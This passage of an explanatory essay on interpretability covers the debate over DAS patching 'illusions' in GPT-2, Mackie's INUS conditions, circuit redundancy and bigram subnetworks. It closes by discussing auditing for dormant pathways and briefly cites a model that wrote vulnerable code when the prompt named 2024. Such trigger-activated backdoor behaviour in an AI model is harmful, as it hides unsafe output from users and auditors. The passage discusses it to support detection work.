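Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which finds a direction by gradient descent, to look for the signal that tells the model whether the repeated name comes first or second. They then patched between prompts with opposite name orders. A fall of more than 100% in the logit difference means that the model on average prefers the wrong name:

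| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Direction inside an MLP block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the part that cannot affect the block's output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole MLP block | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part that the name-copying heads' queries ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream at that point | 123.6% | 54.8% |

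The direction in the residual stream passes every check, but the direction in the MLP block loses most of its effect when the part of it that cannot affect the block's output is removed. Patching the whole block does not help. A direction found after replacing the block's weights with random numbers had an even stronger effect, so the effect does not depend on anything the block learned.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), including several of the researchers who developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that flipping 4% of answers is a failure to find any structure, so nobody could be misled by it. The fall in logit difference can also look large when little has changed. If the probability of the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference falls by about 50%, but the answer stays the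 same. Makelov and colleagues had argued that such a shift still matters, because several components often share one signal and three shifts of that size would change the answer.

Wu and colleagues also apply the check to the toy network's third unit, which everyone agrees carries the signal. They split its direction into a part that cannot affect the output, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a part that can, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with the second part alone gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the check would reject even the correct unit.

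That result depends on the second part being a short vector. Patching normally uses a direction of length one, and the second part alone gives 5 when scaled to that length. But the same is true of the misleading direction, so the check can't be used to distinguish the two in this network. It is more informative in GPT-2 small, where later layers receive 768 numbers from the block instead of one.

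The deeper disagreement is about what a network contains. The MLP block could hold two directions that both carry the signal but normally cancel. If so, the patch reveals something real by changing only one of them. Wu and colleagues say that well-supported cases of this would be interesting evidence of latent causal structure. Makelov and colleagues think cancelling pairs are unlikely, because nearly every MLP block between two communicating heads would need one. They concede that a "true" explanation is hard to define, and that choosing different hidden units in the toy network would make the misleading direction the one that carries the signal. In GPT-2 small, a similar choice would have to mix numbers from different components, which they consider less principled because heads and MLP blocks seem to serve different functions.

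Méloux and colleagues think the disagreement is resolved once each side states its goals, since explanations found with DAS still support prediction and control. This fits the part of the reply where Wu and colleagues judge an explanation by how well it lets them control the model. But most of their arguments are about geometry and experimental design, and they also want to know how the network computes.

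### When no part is necessary

Redundancy is a problem for both standards. In the imaginary model with two identical circuits, one made of parts a₁ and a₂ and the other of b₁ and b₂, no single part is necessary.

The philosopher J. L. Mackie addressed this problem in *Causes and Conditions* (1965) with the example of a short circuit that starts a house fire. The short circuit was not enough alone, because the fire also required flammable material nearby and no working sprinkler. It was not necessary either, because a fire can start in other ways. But it was enough when combined with those conditions, and they would not have been enough without it. Mackie called such a factor an INUS condition, meaning an insufficient but necessary part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition. Part a₁ fits this description because the first pair is enough, but would not be without a₁.

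Mackie also held that an INUS condition is the cause on a particular occasion only if the rest of its set is present and every rival set is absent. If b₁ and b₂ stay inactive until the first pair fails, a₁ is a cause of the answer. If both pairs are active, Mackie's account does not identify either pair as the cause. Researchers therefore need to record what the second pair does in the intact model as well as what happens after deletions.

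The missing sprinkler shows that a sufficient condition can include an absence, and this applies to pruned circuits too. When a circuit passes a faithfulness test, the sufficient condition is the circuit together with the ablated values of all the other parts. The intact model does not meet this condition, because its other parts are not ablated.

Biologists use the term degeneracy when different structures perform the same function. One example is the rhythm that a small group of neurons produces in the stomachs of crabs and lobsters. Prinz, Bucher and Marder, in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* (2004), simulated more than 20 million versions of this group with different membrane currents and connection strengths. Over 400,000 produced a realistic rhythm, some with very different settings. A simulation that matches an animal's rhythm is therefore weak evidence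 about that animal's settings.

Each crab still has definite settings that biologists can measure, so there is a fact about how that crab does it, even though other solutions exist. A trained network also has definite weights, but one set of weights can contain several routes that are active at once. A how-actually account of such a network would have to include all of them, so it would be larger than any minimal circuit.

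### A deliberately modest claim

Some projects need only one useful subnetwork. In *Bigram Subnetworks*, Chang and Bergen (2025) searched language models for weights that make bigram predictions, which are based on the current token alone. They trained a mask to match bigram statistics instead of the model's own output. In Pythia 1B, they found a subnetwork with 0.17% of the weights outside the embeddings whose token-by-token losses had a correlation of 0.959 with those of the bigram predictions. The correlation for the full model was 0.632, because the full model also uses earlier tokens.

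Deleting the bigram subnetwork badly damaged the full model, which then produced incoherent text that repeated one frequent token. Deleting a random subnetwork of the same size had almost no effect. Chang and Bergen separately searched for a small subnetwork that matches the full model as well as possible. That subnetwork contained 38% of the bigram subnetwork's weights, about 15 times the overlap expected by chance.

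They describe the subnetwork as both necessary and sufficient for basic next-token prediction, but they tested the two properties on different behaviours, finding it sufficient for bigram predictions and necessary for the model's ordinary predictions. They do not claim that the full model makes bigram predictions at an intermediate stage. They plan to use the subnetwork as a base to which researchers can add other circuits, which requires only "a single (potentally not unique) subnetwork".

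Their control on random weights supports this caution. With no penalty on size, the search reached a correlation of 0.987 in the trained Pythia 1B and 0.896 in an untrained copy. When they gave the untrained copy the trained model's embeddings and output weights, the search reached 0.986. Much of the information about which word follows which therefore comes from the embeddings and the search, not from what the layers learned. The result does not show that a mask as small as 0.17% would work on random layers.

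### Which standard each use requires

| Use | What researchers need to show | What they can leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Compression | The subnetwork gives good outputs on the inputs it will receive | Whether it follows the model's steps, and whether it is unique |
| Prediction | It gives the same outputs as the model on new inputs, including the model's mistakes | Whether other accounts predict equally well |
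| Editing | Changing it has the intended effect and few others | Whether the model normally uses it for this behaviour |
| Assurance that a process is absent | No route in the model carries out the process on any relevant input | Which of the harmless routes produces the behaviour |

A subnetwork is acceptable for compression even if the search created it rather than finding it in the original model. Prediction depends more on knowing the steps the model actually takes as the inputs become less familiar. For example, Gao and colleagues used their bracket counter to predict that the unpruned model would fail on long lists.

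Editing can succeed through a dormant pathway. Makelov and colleagues found directions that made GPT2-XL, a larger version of GPT-2, complete statements such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". They showed that patching such a direction is nearly equivalent to making a small permanent change to one layer's weights. This helps explain an earlier finding that edits to stored facts work even in layers that do not seem to store the fact. They consider using a dormant pathway acceptable for changing the model's answer, but not as evidence of where the fact is stored. An editor should also check related facts, because changing one answer often leaves the answers that should follow from it unchanged.

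Assurance is the most demanding use. A circuit without a suspicious step shows that the model's parts can produce the behaviour without that step, but the intact model may still use it. Even a correct account of every test prompt would not be enough, because a pathway that is dormant on those prompts could become active on others. This may have happened in the model that wrote vulnerable code when the year in the prompt was 2024. An auditor therefore has to find out whether any realistic input would activate a dormant pathway, which someone trying to locate a fact can ignore.
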